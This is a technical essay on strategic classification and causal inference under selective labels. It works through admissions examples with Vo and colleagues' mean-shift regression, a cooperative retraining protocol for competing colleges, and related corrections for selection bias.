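If every departure from θ*, the causal rule, counted as unjust, a regulator who wanted students to improve as much as possible would sometimes have to push the college towards an unjust rule. When studying also raises SAT scores, the rule that helps students improve most gives the SAT some weight, which moves it away from θ*. Harris and colleagues write that what a decision maker should aim for depends on the setting.

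So the departure by itself seems a poor test of injustice. When the number of places is fixed, every chance one applicant loses goes to another, and who loses and why matters more. A rule that counts the SAT because students study to do well on it is easier to defend than one that counts it to find students from well-off families, even if the weights are the same.

The college's objective also leaves out the applicants it rejects. Liu and colleagues assess admission policies separately by the scores of admitted students, the scores of all applicants, and applicants' chances of admission minus the effort they spend. They find that the simple policy that is best for the school, admitting the top-ranked applicants with certainty, pressures applicants into burdensome effort, and that some randomness reduces this pressure but leaves the school worse off. Under the compromise rule in Vo and colleagues'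 model, every applicant spends 0.5 on effort, whether admitted or rejected. The college's average does not include any benefit that rejected applicants get elsewhere from their better grades.

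## How can causal effects be learned when outcomes are seen only for those selected?

A regulator who wants to check whether a college's rule encourages improvement needs to know EEᵀθ*. The college sees the features of everyone who applies, so it can estimate EEᵀ by varying its weights and recording how the features change. But estimating θ* requires outcomes, and the college never sees the college grades of the applicants it rejects.

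The *selective labels* problem arises when outcomes, or labels, are recorded only for the people selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether they return for a hearing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same obstacle to testing AI systems for high-stakes decisions, because the available data come from the decisions the new system is meant to improve.

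Whether missing outcomes bias the estimates depends on how people are selected. In 2024, Vo and colleagues reran the admissions simulation of Harris and colleagues but kept only a quarter of the students in each round. Two-stage regression still recovered the true coefficients when they chose that quarter at random, but it converged to wrong ones when they chose the students with the highest scores.

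### Why the published rule stops being an instrument

Suppose half of a college's applicants are well off, with a baseline SAT score of 1300, school grades of 2.8 and O = 1.6. The other half are poor, with a baseline SAT score of 1100, grades of 3.0 and O = 0.8. E is the identity, γ is 1 and θ* is (0, 0.5), so a weight of 1 on the SAT raises everyone's SAT score by 100 points. The college admits the half of applicants who score highest under its rule.

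| Weights on SAT and grades | Who gets in | Their SAT | Their school grades | Their O | Their college average | College average if everyone enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Well-off students | 1400 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| (2, 0) | Well-off students | 1500 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| (0, 0.5) | Poor students | 1100 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.55 | 2.90 |

From the first two rows, the college would correctly conclude that SAT scores have no effect. Between the first row and the third, however, the admitted students' grades rise by 0.7 and their college average falls by 0.45, so the college would conclude that an extra grade point lowers the college average by 0.64. If it could see everyone's results, it would find that average grades rose by 0.5 and the college average by 0.25, which gives the true coefficient of 0.5.

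The college chose its weights without regard to anyone's background, and the average O among all applicants is 1.2 under every rule. Among admitted students, it is 1.6 under the first two rules and 0.8 under the third. Admission depends on both the rule and an applicant's background, and statisticians call such a common effect a *collider*. Restricting the data to one value of a collider, in this case to admitted students, creates an association between its causes.

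How much selection biases an estimate depends on what people are selected for. In *Selection Bias When Estimating Average Treatment Effects Using One-sample Instrumental Variable Analysis*, Hughes, Davies and colleagues (2019) examined ten ways people can be selected into a sample. Two-stage regression remains valid if selection is random, or depends only on the instrument or only on the confounders. It becomes biased if selection depends on the variable whose effect is being estimated. A college that admits students on their SAT scores and grades faces this bias when it estimates the effects of those scores and grades.

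Vo and colleagues also consider including admission in the treatment, alongside the features, to avoid conditioning on it. This fails because the data contain no outcomes for rejected applicants, and the hidden influences on admitted students differ from those on applicants in general.

Ordinary regression handles selection better. Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information*, note that off-the-shelf methods work when selection is independent of the outcome given the features. This holds under any single rule if the college admits people on their scores alone. The regression then accurately describes how students with given features do, but that includes the influence of family background, so it is as confounded as before. The college's other method handles confounding but not selection.

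### Pairs of rules that admit the same people

Vo and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing rules in pairs, where one rule is a scaled copy of the other. The college has to select applicants by their order alone. It can use ranking selection, in which an applicant's chance of admission is their rank among those facing the same rule, or admit a fixed top share. As with the college that penalised grades, scaling the weights leaves the order unchanged when everyone responds alike. Each applicant therefore has the same chance of admission under both rules, and the admitted students have the same mix of baselines and the same average O.

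When the college subtracts one round's averages from the other's, O cancels:

change in average outcome = (change in average features)·θ*,

with all averages taken over admitted students. Each pair of rules gives one equation of this kind.

| Weights on SAT and grades | SAT of admitted students | Their school grades | Their college average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1350 | 3.3 | 3.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1400 | 3.8 | 3.50 |
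| (1, 0) | 1400 | 2.8 | 3.00 |
| (2, 0) | 1500 | 2.8 | 3.00 |

Let s again be the effect of 100 SAT points and g the effect of a grade point. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) moves the features by (0.5, 0.5) and the outcome by 0.25. Going from (1, 0) to (2, 0) moves the features by (1, 0) and the outcome by 0. So

0.5s + 0.5g = 0.25

s = 0,

and g = 0.5. Both coefficients are right, even though the college has seen no poor student's results.

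Different pairs of rules can admit different people. The rules (0, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) both admit the poor students. From the first rule to the second, their grades rise from 3.25 to 3.5 and their college average rises from 2.425 to 2.55, which is again half a point per grade point. The college can get a wrong estimate only if it compares rules from different pairs, as in the first table.

With m features, the college needs at least m pairs that point in different directions, which takes 2m rounds. With ten features, that is at least twenty rounds. The method of Shavit and colleagues would take eleven, but it needs everyone's outcomes. In practice the college would publish many pairs and regress the changes in outcome on the changes in features, which Vo and colleagues call *mean-shift linear regression*.

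The method is also less unfair than fully random rules, because an applicant has the same chance of admission under both rules in a pair. But the college still has to try different directions, which changes who gets in.

### The simulation

Vo and colleagues tested mean-shift regression on the same simulated college they had used to test the best selection rule. With more rounds, the mean-shift estimates converged to the true coefficients, while those from ordinary and two-stage regression converged to wrong values. When they made the college more selective, two-stage regression became less accurate, but mean-shift regression stayed about as accurate as before.

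This is good evidence that the algebra works when its assumptions hold, but the test was easy. The simulated weights varied enormously, as in Harris and colleagues' simulation, and each round had 500 admitted students to average over.

Mean-shift regression would remain biased at a smaller college that makes modest changes to its rule, however many rounds the college ran. Suppose it admits 100 students a round, their grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each pair of rules shifts the average grade by 0.1. The chance difference in average grades between two such classes has a variance of 0.005, compared with 0.01 for the deliberate shift. Chance then accounts for a third of the variation in average grades between paired rounds, and classes that happen to have better grades also tend to have better-off students. Mean-shift regression would therefore keep a third of the bias that ordinary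 regression has among the admitted students. The college could avoid this by predicting each shift from the published weights, as two-stage regression does, instead of using the observed shift.

### What breaks the method

The method works only if applicants respond to points while the college selects by rank. If applicants cared only about getting in, they would respond identically to the rules (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), and the college would learn nothing from comparing the two.

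Suppose the college in the example uses a fixed cut-off and admits everyone with at least 3 points. Under the weights (0.5, 0.5), the well-off students score 3.4 and the poor students 2.5, so only the well-off get in. Under (1, 1), the scores are 7.8 and 6.0, so everyone gets in. The average result of admitted students falls from 3.25 to 3.15, although every applicant has improved by 0.25. Something similar happens if admissions officers add a fixed number of points for an interview, because doubling the published weights halves the interview's influence.

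Elwert and Segarra (2020), in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection*, calculated how large the bias from a fixed cut-off is in a simpler case. There is one feature, effects are linear, all variables are normally distributed with variance 1, and people enter the data if a selection score that depends on the feature passes the cut-off. If confounding biases ordinary regression by b, the instrument's estimate is off by

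−b·ψr² / (1 − ψr²),

where r is the effect of the feature on the selection score, and ψ rises from 0 towards 1 as the cut-off excludes more people. Suppose the feature alone decides who is selected, so that r = 1. If the cut-off excludes a tenth of people, the instrument's bias is 0.4 times as large as that of ordinary regression. If it excludes half, the bias is 1.75 times as large, and the college would do better to ignore its instrument. The instrument is always the less biased of the two when fewer than about 29% are excluded.

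Elwert and Segarra prove that, in certain models, the two biases have opposite signs, so the true effect lies between the two estimates. A college that can't change its cut-off could at least report that range, but the result may not hold when the college selects on more than one feature, as colleges usually do.

**Unequal ability to respond.** If applicants differ in E, an applicant's rank under the rule kθ depends on

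B·θ + kγ‖Eᵀθ‖².

The second term matters more as k grows, so larger weights favour people who respond more strongly. Suppose any given weight on grades raises well-off students' grades by twice as much as poor students'. Under (0, 0.1), poor students reach 3.1 and well-off students 3.0, so the poor students get in. Under (0, 0.3), poor students reach 3.3 and well-off students 3.4, so the well-off students get in instead. The average result of admitted students rises from 2.35 to 3.30. Better grades account for 0.15 of this rise, and the switch from poor to well-off students accounts for the other 0.80.

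In an appendix, Vo and colleagues tested mean-shift regression in the same two ways as their selection rule, with unequal effort conversion matrices and with a logistic curve. In general, the estimates got worse as the departures from the assumptions grew, but they were no worse than those of ordinary or two-stage regression. This offers limited reassurance, because both methods were already biased in this setting. The appendix includes no tests with fixed cut-offs or a changing pool of applicants.

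Paired rounds have to draw on the same population. If a recession lowered the average O of students admitted under (1, 1) by 0.1, the college would measure a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.25 from the first pair and estimate g as 0.3. This risk grows with the time between the two rounds. A college could remove it by publishing both rules in the same year, each to a random half of its applicants, and ranking each half separately. Ranking selection allows this because it compares people only with others who face the same rule.

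### Other corrections for selection

The most common alternative is *inverse probability weighting*. An admitted student who had a one-in-four chance of admission counts four times, to represent that student and three similar applicants who were turned away. Researchers have to know each person's chance of selection, and nobody's chance can be zero.

Weighting for selection can change a study's conclusion. In 2019, Hughes and colleagues used a rise in the British school-leaving age as an instrument for the effect of staying in school on smoking. Their data came from the UK Biobank, a health study. Only 5.5% of those invited joined, and educated people were more likely to take part. Without weights, staying in school appeared to raise the chance of being a current smoker by 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 5.0. With weights, the estimate was a reduction of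 4.5 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 6.6. To build the weights, they assumed that taking part depended only on education. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, which studies genetic instruments, found in simulations that weighting helps only if researchers can model the chance of selection accurately. When selection bias was moderate, a wrong model could do more harm than the bias.

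A college is in a better position than a health study because it knows its own admissions rule. Under ranking selection as Vo and colleagues define it, each applicant's chance of admission equals their rank, the share of other applicants they outscore. The college could therefore weight its two-stage regression exactly, without needing paired rules or equal responses. The estimates would be noisy, though, because an applicant who outscores only 1% of the others has a 1% chance of admission and, if admitted, gets a weight of 100. If the college instead admits the top half, as in the simulation, everyone else has zero chance of admission, and no weight can represent them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when no hidden factors are involved.

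Economists often use a correction that James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It first models who is selected, then adds a term to the outcome regression for the hidden influences expected among those selected. In its standard form, it assumes that the hidden influences on selection and on the outcome are jointly normal. It also needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome to be reliable. The correction suits cases in which people are selected for reasons missing from the data. The college in this model selects on features it can see, and those features are related to O, which Heckman's standard correction assumes they are not.

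Real admissions officers may also act on information that is not in the records, such as an impression from an interview. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) treats this as an identification problem, which more data of the same kind will not solve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which compares algorithms by their accuracy and fairness, gets exact answers only by assuming that the records explain selection and that everyone has some chance of being selected. Without the first assumption, it gives partial results. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses the fact that someone rejected by one decision maker might have been accepted by another.

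In the model of Vo and colleagues, the college could also use the features of rejected applicants, a simpler approach that they leave aside. If everyone responds alike, the college can estimate from all its applicants how far a rule moved their features, and subtract that amount to recover each person's baseline. It can then compare admitted students who have the same baseline but faced different rules, because their average O is the same under each rule. In the example, the well-off students are admitted under (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), with college averages of 3.00, 3.25 and 3.50, and these three rules are enough to find both coefficients. The method also works with fixed cut-offs, as long as students with the same baseline are admitted under enough different rules. It fails if applicants differ in how they respond, because the college can't tell a high baseline from a strong response.

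## What changes when several decision makers publish rules to the same people?

A college with no rivals can work out how its applicants will respond to a change in its weights. Once a second college recruits from the same applicants, the first can't predict their response from its own rule alone, because students prepare one set of features and show it to both. The second college's offers also affect which students enroll at the first. Vo and colleagues extend their model of selection to cover both kinds of interference.

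### One effort for all the rules

Let γᵢ be how much a student values a point from college i. The student now chooses the effort a that maximises

γ₁X·θ₁ + γ₂X·θ₂ + … − ½‖a‖².

Every score is linear in the same features, so the student is in the same position as if a single college had published the weighted sum of all the rules. The best response is therefore

a = Eᵀ(γ₁θ₁ + γ₂θ₂ + …).

Vo and colleagues assume that all students have the same E and the same γs, perhaps because they agree on which colleges are prestigious. The average improvement at college i is then

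(γ₁θ₁ + γ₂θ₂ + …)·EEᵀθᵢ*.

Only the causal coefficients θᵢ* in this expression belong to college i alone. The effort depends on everyone's rules.

For example, suppose E is the identity matrix and the first college has θ₁* = (0, 0.5), so only grades matter there. It publishes θ₁ = (0, 1), which puts all the weight on grades. Students value its points at 0.4 and the rival's at 0.6.

| Rival's rule (SAT, grades) | Effort on test preparation | Effort on study | Improvement at the first college |
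|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.36 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

In the second row, the first college gets more improvement from the rival's rule than from its own. In the third, the rival's use of the SAT doesn't harm the first college, but it raises the cost of students' effort from 0.08 to 0.26. In the last row, the rival takes points off for good grades. This penalty outweighs the first college's reward for them, so students let their grades fall.

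A rival's SAT rule can even increase improvement at the first college. If a unit of study also adds 50 SAT points, students study partly to do better under the rival's rule, and the third-row figure for improvement at the first college rises to 0.35.

The rules' effects add up here because each activity gets harder only as students do more of that activity, so more test preparation doesn't make studying harder. Students with a fixed number of hours, like those in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, would respond differently. The combined weights in the third row are 0.6 on the SAT and 0.4 on grades, so these students would spend every hour on test preparation, and the first college would get no improvement.

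### Is it enough to regulate one college?

Vo and colleagues conclude that, under certain assumptions, a regulator can protect the students who enrol at one college by regulating that college alone. They argue that a college's own rule adds γᵢθᵢ·EEᵀθᵢ* to the improvement of its entrants, whatever its rivals do. The regulator can therefore get the most improvement that the college's rule can produce by making this term as large as possible.

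But the first college in the table already publishes the rule that produces the most improvement, and its entrants still end up slightly worse than if nobody had responded to any rule. Its rule adds 0.20, while the rival's takes away 0.24. So regulating one college guarantees that its entrants do better than they would if it published no rule, but not that they improve.

If every rule has a length of at most 1, the worst that can happen to a college publishing its most improving rule is

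(γᵢ − sum of the rivals' γs) × ‖EEᵀθᵢ*‖.

Here that is (0.4 − 0.6) × 0.5 = −0.1, which occurs if the rival publishes (0, −1). A college can therefore protect its entrants on its own only if students care about it at least as much as about all its rivals combined. A dominant employer in a small town might meet that condition, but one of twenty similar colleges would not.

Regulating both colleges separately may not help either. Suppose the rival has θ₂* = (0.5, 0.1), so whatever the SAT measures matters a lot there and grades matter a little, and suppose selecting on grades brings it students with worse prospects (α₂ = (0, −0.46)). The formula for a single college, with γ = 0.6, then gives (0.6, −0.8) as its best rule. This rule also passes the regulator's test that a college must not discourage improvement among its own students, because 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 is above zero. Both colleges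 comply, and the first college's entrants still get worse. To prevent this, the regulator would have to check the combined effort against each college's causal coefficients, so it would need to know every college's θ* and how much students value each college.

### A best rule whatever the rivals do

In the example, a college's results depend on its entrants' base performance as well as on what students work on. With several colleges, a rival can draw away some of a college's strongest admits, so its entrants' base performance depends on which offers students accept.

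Vo and colleagues handle this with an additivity assumption. They suppose that the base performance of a college's entrants is a sum of separate parts:

base performance = (part that depends on its own rule) + (part that depends on the rivals' rules) + constant.

Improvement already splits up in the same way. The college's whole objective then consists of a part that depends on the rule it chooses and a part that doesn't. The rule that maximises the first part is therefore best against every possible set of rivals, which game theorists call a *dominant strategy*. A very cautious college that expected its rivals to work together to make its entrants do as badly as possible would choose the same rule.

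If the college's own part is also linear, αᵢ·θᵢ + βᵢ, and every rule has a length of at most 1, the best rule is

θᵢ = (αᵢ + γᵢEEᵀθᵢ*) / ‖αᵢ + γᵢEEᵀθᵢ*‖.

This is the single college's formula with γᵢ in place of γ. The college can estimate it with the same regression as before, but should use only rounds in which its rivals' rules stay the same.

The formula also implies that competition can weaken a college's reasons to encourage improvement. When α was (0.3, 0) and a college had its applicants' full attention, its best rule was (0.51, 0.86), which put most weight on grades. If competition lowers γ₁ to 0.4, the best rule becomes (0.83, 0.55), which favors the SAT. The college has less influence over what students do, so it gains relatively more from picking students who would do well anyway.

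### Does additivity hold when rivals make offers too?

Additivity means that if a college switches from one rule to another, the base performance of its entrants changes by the same amount whatever its rivals do. This assumption is hard to believe when rivals compete for some of the same people. A small example shows how additivity can fail.

Applicants fall into four equal groups, by whether their SAT scores and grades are high or low. If students did not respond to the rules, those high on both would average 3.4 at the first college, those high only on the SAT 2.8, and those high only on grades 2.6. Each college admits the half of applicants who score highest under its rule, so when each college uses one feature, nobody who is low on both gets in. Students with two offers choose the first college 40% of the time. The causal coefficients, E and the γs are the same as in the first table.

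| Rival selects on | First college selects on | Base performance of its entrants | Improvement | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Grades | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Grades | SAT | 2.97 | 0.30 | 3.27 |
| SAT | Grades | 2.83 | 0.20 | 3.03 |
| SAT | SAT | 3.10 | 0 | 3.10 |

The first college should reward grades if its rival rewards grades, and the SAT if its rival rewards the SAT, so no single rule is best in both cases.

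When both colleges select on grades, the rival takes 60% of each group that the first college admits, so the mix of entrants stays even. When the rival selects on the SAT, it takes 60% of the students who are high on both and none of those who are high only on grades. This leaves the first college mostly with students who are high only on grades, the weaker of the two groups. If the first college switches from grades to the SAT, its base performance falls by 0.03 when the rival selects on grades and rises by 0.27 when the rival selects on the SAT. Under additivity, the two changes would be equal.

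I expect the assumption to work best for the college that everyone prefers. If all students with two offers chose that college, the rival could never take any of its admits, and the rival's rule would not affect their base performance. The assumption is also reasonable if few students get offers from both colleges. It is least plausible for a college that many applicants treat as a second choice.

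In the simulation by Vo and colleagues, students with several offers choose among them at random, with probabilities set by the γs, so here too a rival's offers affect who enrols at a college. The appendix tests how sensitive the results are to several assumptions, but only with a single college, so it does not test additivity.

### The two-college simulation

In 2024, Vo and colleagues published a test of the best rule against a rival. Two colleges, each set up like the one in the single-college simulation, recruited from the same applicants, who valued both colleges equally. Each college used one of the three rules from that simulation. The table gives the average outcome of the first college's entrants.

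| Rival's rule | First college: best rule | First college: ordinary regression | First college: causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 2.529 | 2.507 | 2.506 |
| Ordinary regression | 2.561 | 2.546 | 2.545 |
| Causal rule | 2.560 | 2.546 | 2.544 |

The best rule leads in every row, as the theorem predicts, but only by 0.014 to 0.023. Each average has a standard error of 0.028 or 0.029. If the averages are independent, the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 0.04, so chance could easily produce leads of this size. A small real advantage is plausible because the single-college test showed a similar lead with much smaller standard errors, but the two-college results add little to that evidence.

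The simulation results also don't show whether additivity holds. If it does, the best rule should beat the causal rule by the same amount in every row. The gap is 0.023 in the first row and 0.016 in the other two, but the noise is far too large to tell whether that difference is real. The two colleges were also very similar, so the simulation left out cases where a rival's rule pulls students in a different direction.

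### When are applicants' chances protected?

Vo and colleagues also extend their limit on how many applicants lose much of their chance of selection when a college moves from its causal rule θᵢ* to its best rule θᵢ′. The limit relies on the extra points that everyone gains by responding to the new rule, and with several colleges those points also depend on the effort that students make for the rivals. The rivals' contribution is the sum, over every other college j, of

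γⱼθⱼ·EEᵀ(θᵢ′ − θᵢ*).

If θⱼ·EEᵀ(θᵢ′ − θᵢ*) is negative, work that students do for rival college j counts for less at college i under θᵢ′ than under θᵢ*. The extended result therefore requires this quantity to be at least zero for every rival. It also requires every college's α to lie along its own EEᵀθ*, so that each college's best rule is also the one that most improves its entrants.

Vo and colleagues interpret the extra condition as requiring the colleges that students care about to have similar enough causal coefficients. Given the other assumptions, the condition always holds if the colleges' coefficients are positive multiples of one another. It also holds in their example of two colleges with coefficients (0.4, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7), where a unit of effort moves the first feature by 2 and the second by 1. The first college's best rule in that example is about (0.87, 0.49).

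It would fail in this example if the rival published causal coefficients that put more than about 4.6 times as much weight on the second feature as on the first. Students would then work mainly on the second feature because of the rival's rule, while the first college cut its weight on that feature from 0.9 to 0.49.

The same inequality also means that when the first college switches to its best rule, students' scores at the rival rise, because the extra effort goes into things the rival rewards. If the rival's decisions depend only on each applicant's own score, no applicant's chance of admission there falls.

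Both results are only about points, though. Extra points help applicants with a lender that approves everyone above a fixed score, but, as in the single-college case, they cancel out when the number of places is fixed. The effect on points then neither gives applicants extra protection when colleges are similar nor does them extra harm when colleges are dissimilar.

### Rules that people meet one after another

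The model assumes that all the colleges see the same features at the same time. But people often face one decision after another and can change their features in between. A job candidate might present as a generalist to the human resources department and as a specialist to the technical interviewers a week later.

*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) compares passing several tests at once with passing them in sequence. In its example, an applicant starts with features x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and the effort of changing them equals the distance moved. The first test requires 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1, and the second requires x₁ ≥ 1.

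- To pass both at once, the applicant has to move to (1, 1), at a cost of √2, or about 1.41.
- To pass them in sequence, the applicant can move to (0, 0.25), pass the first test, and then move to (1, 0.25). The total cost is 1.25.

At the final position the applicant would fail the first test, but no longer has to pass it. Cohen and colleagues call this a *zig-zag* strategy. Their formula for the best path gives a slightly lower cost of 1.24. The saving can be far larger with other tests. They construct pairs of tests that cost at most 3 to pass one after the other but arbitrarily much to pass at the same time.

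The saving comes from the first test's negative weight on x₁, which the second test rewards. Cohen and colleagues prove that zig-zagging gains nothing if no test penalises an increase in any feature, at least when the cost is a distance of the usual kind. A negative weight also caused the damage in the two-college example. A student can't satisfy both a college that rewards grades and one that penalises them when both look at the same time, but can partly satisfy both when they look in sequence.

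The order of the tests also matters. If the applicant in the example has to pass the test on x₁ first, going straight to (1, 1) takes the least effort and zig-zagging doesn't help. An applicant who doesn't know the order may prepare for the wrong test and fail. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) analyses mechanisms that give two tests in a random order without telling the applicant which comes first.

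Cohen and colleagues propose a simpler defence for a firm that wants to accept no unqualified applicants. If each applicant can change their features by a total distance of at most τ, the firm raises the threshold of every test by τ (with weights scaled to length 1). Anyone who originally fell short on some test then can't reach its new threshold. Among defences that let in no unqualified applicants, this one accepts the largest number of qualified applicants. It accepts more of them when the tests are given in sequence than all at once, because passing in sequence never requires a larger total change. However, it still rejects some qualified people. Someone who only just meets two unrelated requirements would have to change their features by √2 times τ to pass both raised tests, which is more than they can manage.

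This analysis treats every change as gaming. When some changes are real improvements, a sequence of decisions can instead favour honest effort, because skill lasts and a faked result doesn't. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* works out how much this helps. Let c⁺ be the cost of a unit of improvement, ρ the share of skill that remains in the next period, and β how much a person values the next period relative to this one. A unit of skill gained today saves ρ units of work tomorrow, so its effective cost is

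(1 − βρ)c⁺.

If gaming costs less than the effective cost of improvement, no series of thresholds will get anyone to improve. When β and ρ are both 0.8, that effective cost is 36% of the original cost, so improvement can be worthwhile even when gaming costs considerably less per unit.

The thresholds still have to be well spaced. In this model, reaching a higher level also brings resources that build skill. If the next threshold is too low, people game their way up and rely on those resources to build their skill afterward. If it is too high, they game or give up. In simulations that took people's starting points from credit scores, a designer who overestimated ρ by 10% set thresholds so high that everyone ended up gaming.

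*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* also finds that small steps favour honest effort. It proves that if the steps are small enough, a person who only improves can do better in the long run than one who only games, when each looks just one step ahead. The proof doesn't cover cases where gaming is much easier than improving, and the main simulation used similar cost parameters for the two, 0.80 for improvement and 0.75 for gaming.

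In both models, a single designer sets every threshold. When a school, a college and an employer judge the same person in turn, each sets its own threshold, and none has a particular reason to choose the spacing between thresholds that would make honest effort worthwhile across all three.

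## Can decision makers who share a population still learn causal effects?

Mean-shift regression lets a college learn θ* from the students it selects, provided the same kinds of students enrol in both of its paired rounds, so that their average O cancels. When a rival recruits from the same applicants, the college can still make offers to the same people in both rounds, but it can't control which of them the rival takes.

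### When a rival changes its rule between the two rounds

Suppose two colleges each admit half of the applicants, and students with both offers choose the first college a third of the time. They value its points at 1/3 and the rival's at 2/3, and E is the identity matrix. The first college selects on grades. Everyone it admits has baseline grades of 3.0. Half of them have high SAT scores and O = 1.4, and the other half have low SAT scores and O = 1.0. The college already knows that the SAT doesn't affect its students' results, so it needs only one equation to find the effect of a grade point, which is 0.5.

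| | First college's rule (SAT, grades) | Rival's rule | School grades of first college's entrants | Their O | Their college average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | (0, 0.3) | (0.45, 0) | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.65 |
| Second round, rival unchanged | (0, 0.6) | (0.45, 0) | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.70 |
| Second round, rival switches | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.45) | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.95 |

If the rival keeps its rule, the college average rises by 0.05 while grades rise by 0.1, so the college correctly estimates the effect as 0.5. If the rival switches from the SAT to grades, the college average rises by 0.30 while grades rise by 0.4, so the college estimates it as 0.75.

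The switch also makes students study more, but that doesn't mislead the college, because it sees their better grades. The change in the rival's offers does. While the rival selects on the SAT, it makes offers to only the high-SAT half of the first college's admits and takes two-thirds of them, so they make up a quarter of the entrants. Once the rival selects on grades, it takes two-thirds of both halves, so the high-SAT students make up half of the entrants. This raises average O by 0.1, and the college attributes that rise to grades.

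The error is the change in average O divided by the change in average grades, here 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If grades had risen by only 0.1, the same hidden shift in O would have produced an error of 1 and an estimate three times the true effect. Larger classes wouldn't reduce the error, because the two groups of entrants really do differ.

### The cooperative protocol

Vo and colleagues propose that all the colleges keep their selection constant at the same time. A group of colleges follows the *cooperative protocol* in two rounds if every college uses ranking selection in both and its rule in one round is a positive multiple of its rule in the other. Each college can choose its own multiple.

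They prove that if every college follows the protocol, then for each college i

change in average outcome = (change in average features)·θᵢ*,

where the averages are over the students who enrol there. The proof goes as follows:

1. Because all students respond alike, scaling a rule leaves their order at each college unchanged, as it does for a single college.
2. Each applicant therefore has the same chance of an offer from every college in both rounds.
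3. Which college a student joins depends only on the offers they hold, so students with a given baseline are equally likely to enrol at college i in both rounds.
4. By Bayes' rule, the entrants at college i have the same mix of baselines in both rounds, and the same average O.
5. Subtracting one round from the other removes O.

In the third step, Vo and colleagues assume that all students choose among offers in the same way. The proof would still work if students had private reasons for preferring one college, as long as they would make the same choice in both rounds.

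To collect enough equations, Vo and colleagues' algorithm divides time into blocks of η rounds. In one block, each college publishes a new random rule every round. In the next, it publishes scaled copies of those rules in the same order, so each copy comes η rounds after its original. For each pair of rounds, each college calculates the changes in its average features and outcomes. It then regresses the changes in outcomes on the changes in features.

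Colleges that use different values of η pair different rounds. With η = 1, a college pairs round 1 with round 2 and round 3 with round 4. With η = 2, it pairs round 1 with round 3 and round 2 with round 4. If one college uses η = 1 and another uses η = 2, the second switches to an unrelated rule between the first's two paired rounds, as the rival did in the table.

### Who has to experiment?

The scaling factor can be 1, so a college that ranks its applicants can follow the protocol by keeping its rule unchanged. It can also learn from a rival's experiment, because students show the same features to both colleges. Suppose the rival in the example has θ₂* = (0.5, 0.1). Both colleges start with their first-round rules, and then each doubles its weights in turn.

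| Step | Change in students' SAT and grades | Change in first college's average | Change in rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First college doubles its weight on grades | (0, +0.1) | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Rival doubles its weight on the SAT | (+0.3, 0) | 0 | +0.15 |

After three rounds, each college has learned both of its coefficients without ever changing which students it admits. To learn both, a single college would have had to publish rules that pointed in different directions, but these two colleges' existing rules already point in different directions.

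Small changes are hard to measure, though. The rival's gain in the first row is 0.01, no larger than the standard error in the earlier calculation with 3,200 students under each rule. When a college that students care little about doubles its weights, the students' features change only slightly, so the college depends heavily on experiments at more popular colleges.

### The simulations

In 2024, Vo and colleagues tested the protocol in their two-college simulation. Both colleges obtained unbiased estimates of how school grades affect college results when they released their scaled rules in the same rounds, but their estimates remained biased when they released the rules in different rounds.

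A second test had three colleges. A and B always coordinated their rule changes, while C either joined them or changed its rule on its own schedule. After 100 rounds, C's estimates were substantially more accurate if it had joined. A's and B's were more accurate too, so C's independent changes had made their estimates worse even though they coordinated with each other.

The simulated students all responded alike and valued the colleges equally, as the theorem requires or allows, so these tests mainly confirm the algebra. They would also take a long time in real admissions. A hundred rounds would take a century for a college that admits students once a year, and a little over eight years for a lender that revises its rule monthly.

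### Could a college manage without its rivals' help?

Vo and colleagues say that no college can correct the selection bias alone. That is true of their regression, but a college could try a different regression. Suppose it tossed a coin to decide whether to use the larger or the smaller copy of its rule first. In the example, the rival's switch from the SAT to grades adds 0.3 to entrants' grades and 0.25 to their college average, whichever copy comes first.

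| Order of the first college's rules | Change in grades | Change in college average |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3), then (0, 0.6) | +0.4 | +0.30 |
| (0, 0.6), then (0, 0.3) | +0.2 | +0.20 |

The rows differ by 0.2 in grades and 0.10 in the college average, and dividing the second difference by the first gives the correct effect of 0.5. In effect, the college uses its coin toss as an instrumental variable.

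The rivals must still select by rank, because with a fixed cut-off they would admit more students whenever the first college got everyone to study harder. They also must not react to the first college's rule, for example by retraining after the first round of each pair. The first college would need many pairs, because the rival's switch moves the first college's average five times as much as the first college's own change does, which is noise that the protocol removes.

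Publishing both copies in the same year, each to a random half of applicants, works less well when a college has rivals. The half facing larger weights on grades studies more. A rival that also counts grades ranks the two halves together and makes more offers to the half that studied more, so the entrants from the two halves differ.

### Would institutions comply?

A college that wants accurate causal estimates has no reason to break the agreed retraining schedule, since doing so spoils its own estimates as well as everyone else's. But it may not want them much, because it can find its best rule without them. The demand comes mainly from the regulator. A college that expected the estimates to lead to tighter regulation could hold up the project just by retraining every year.

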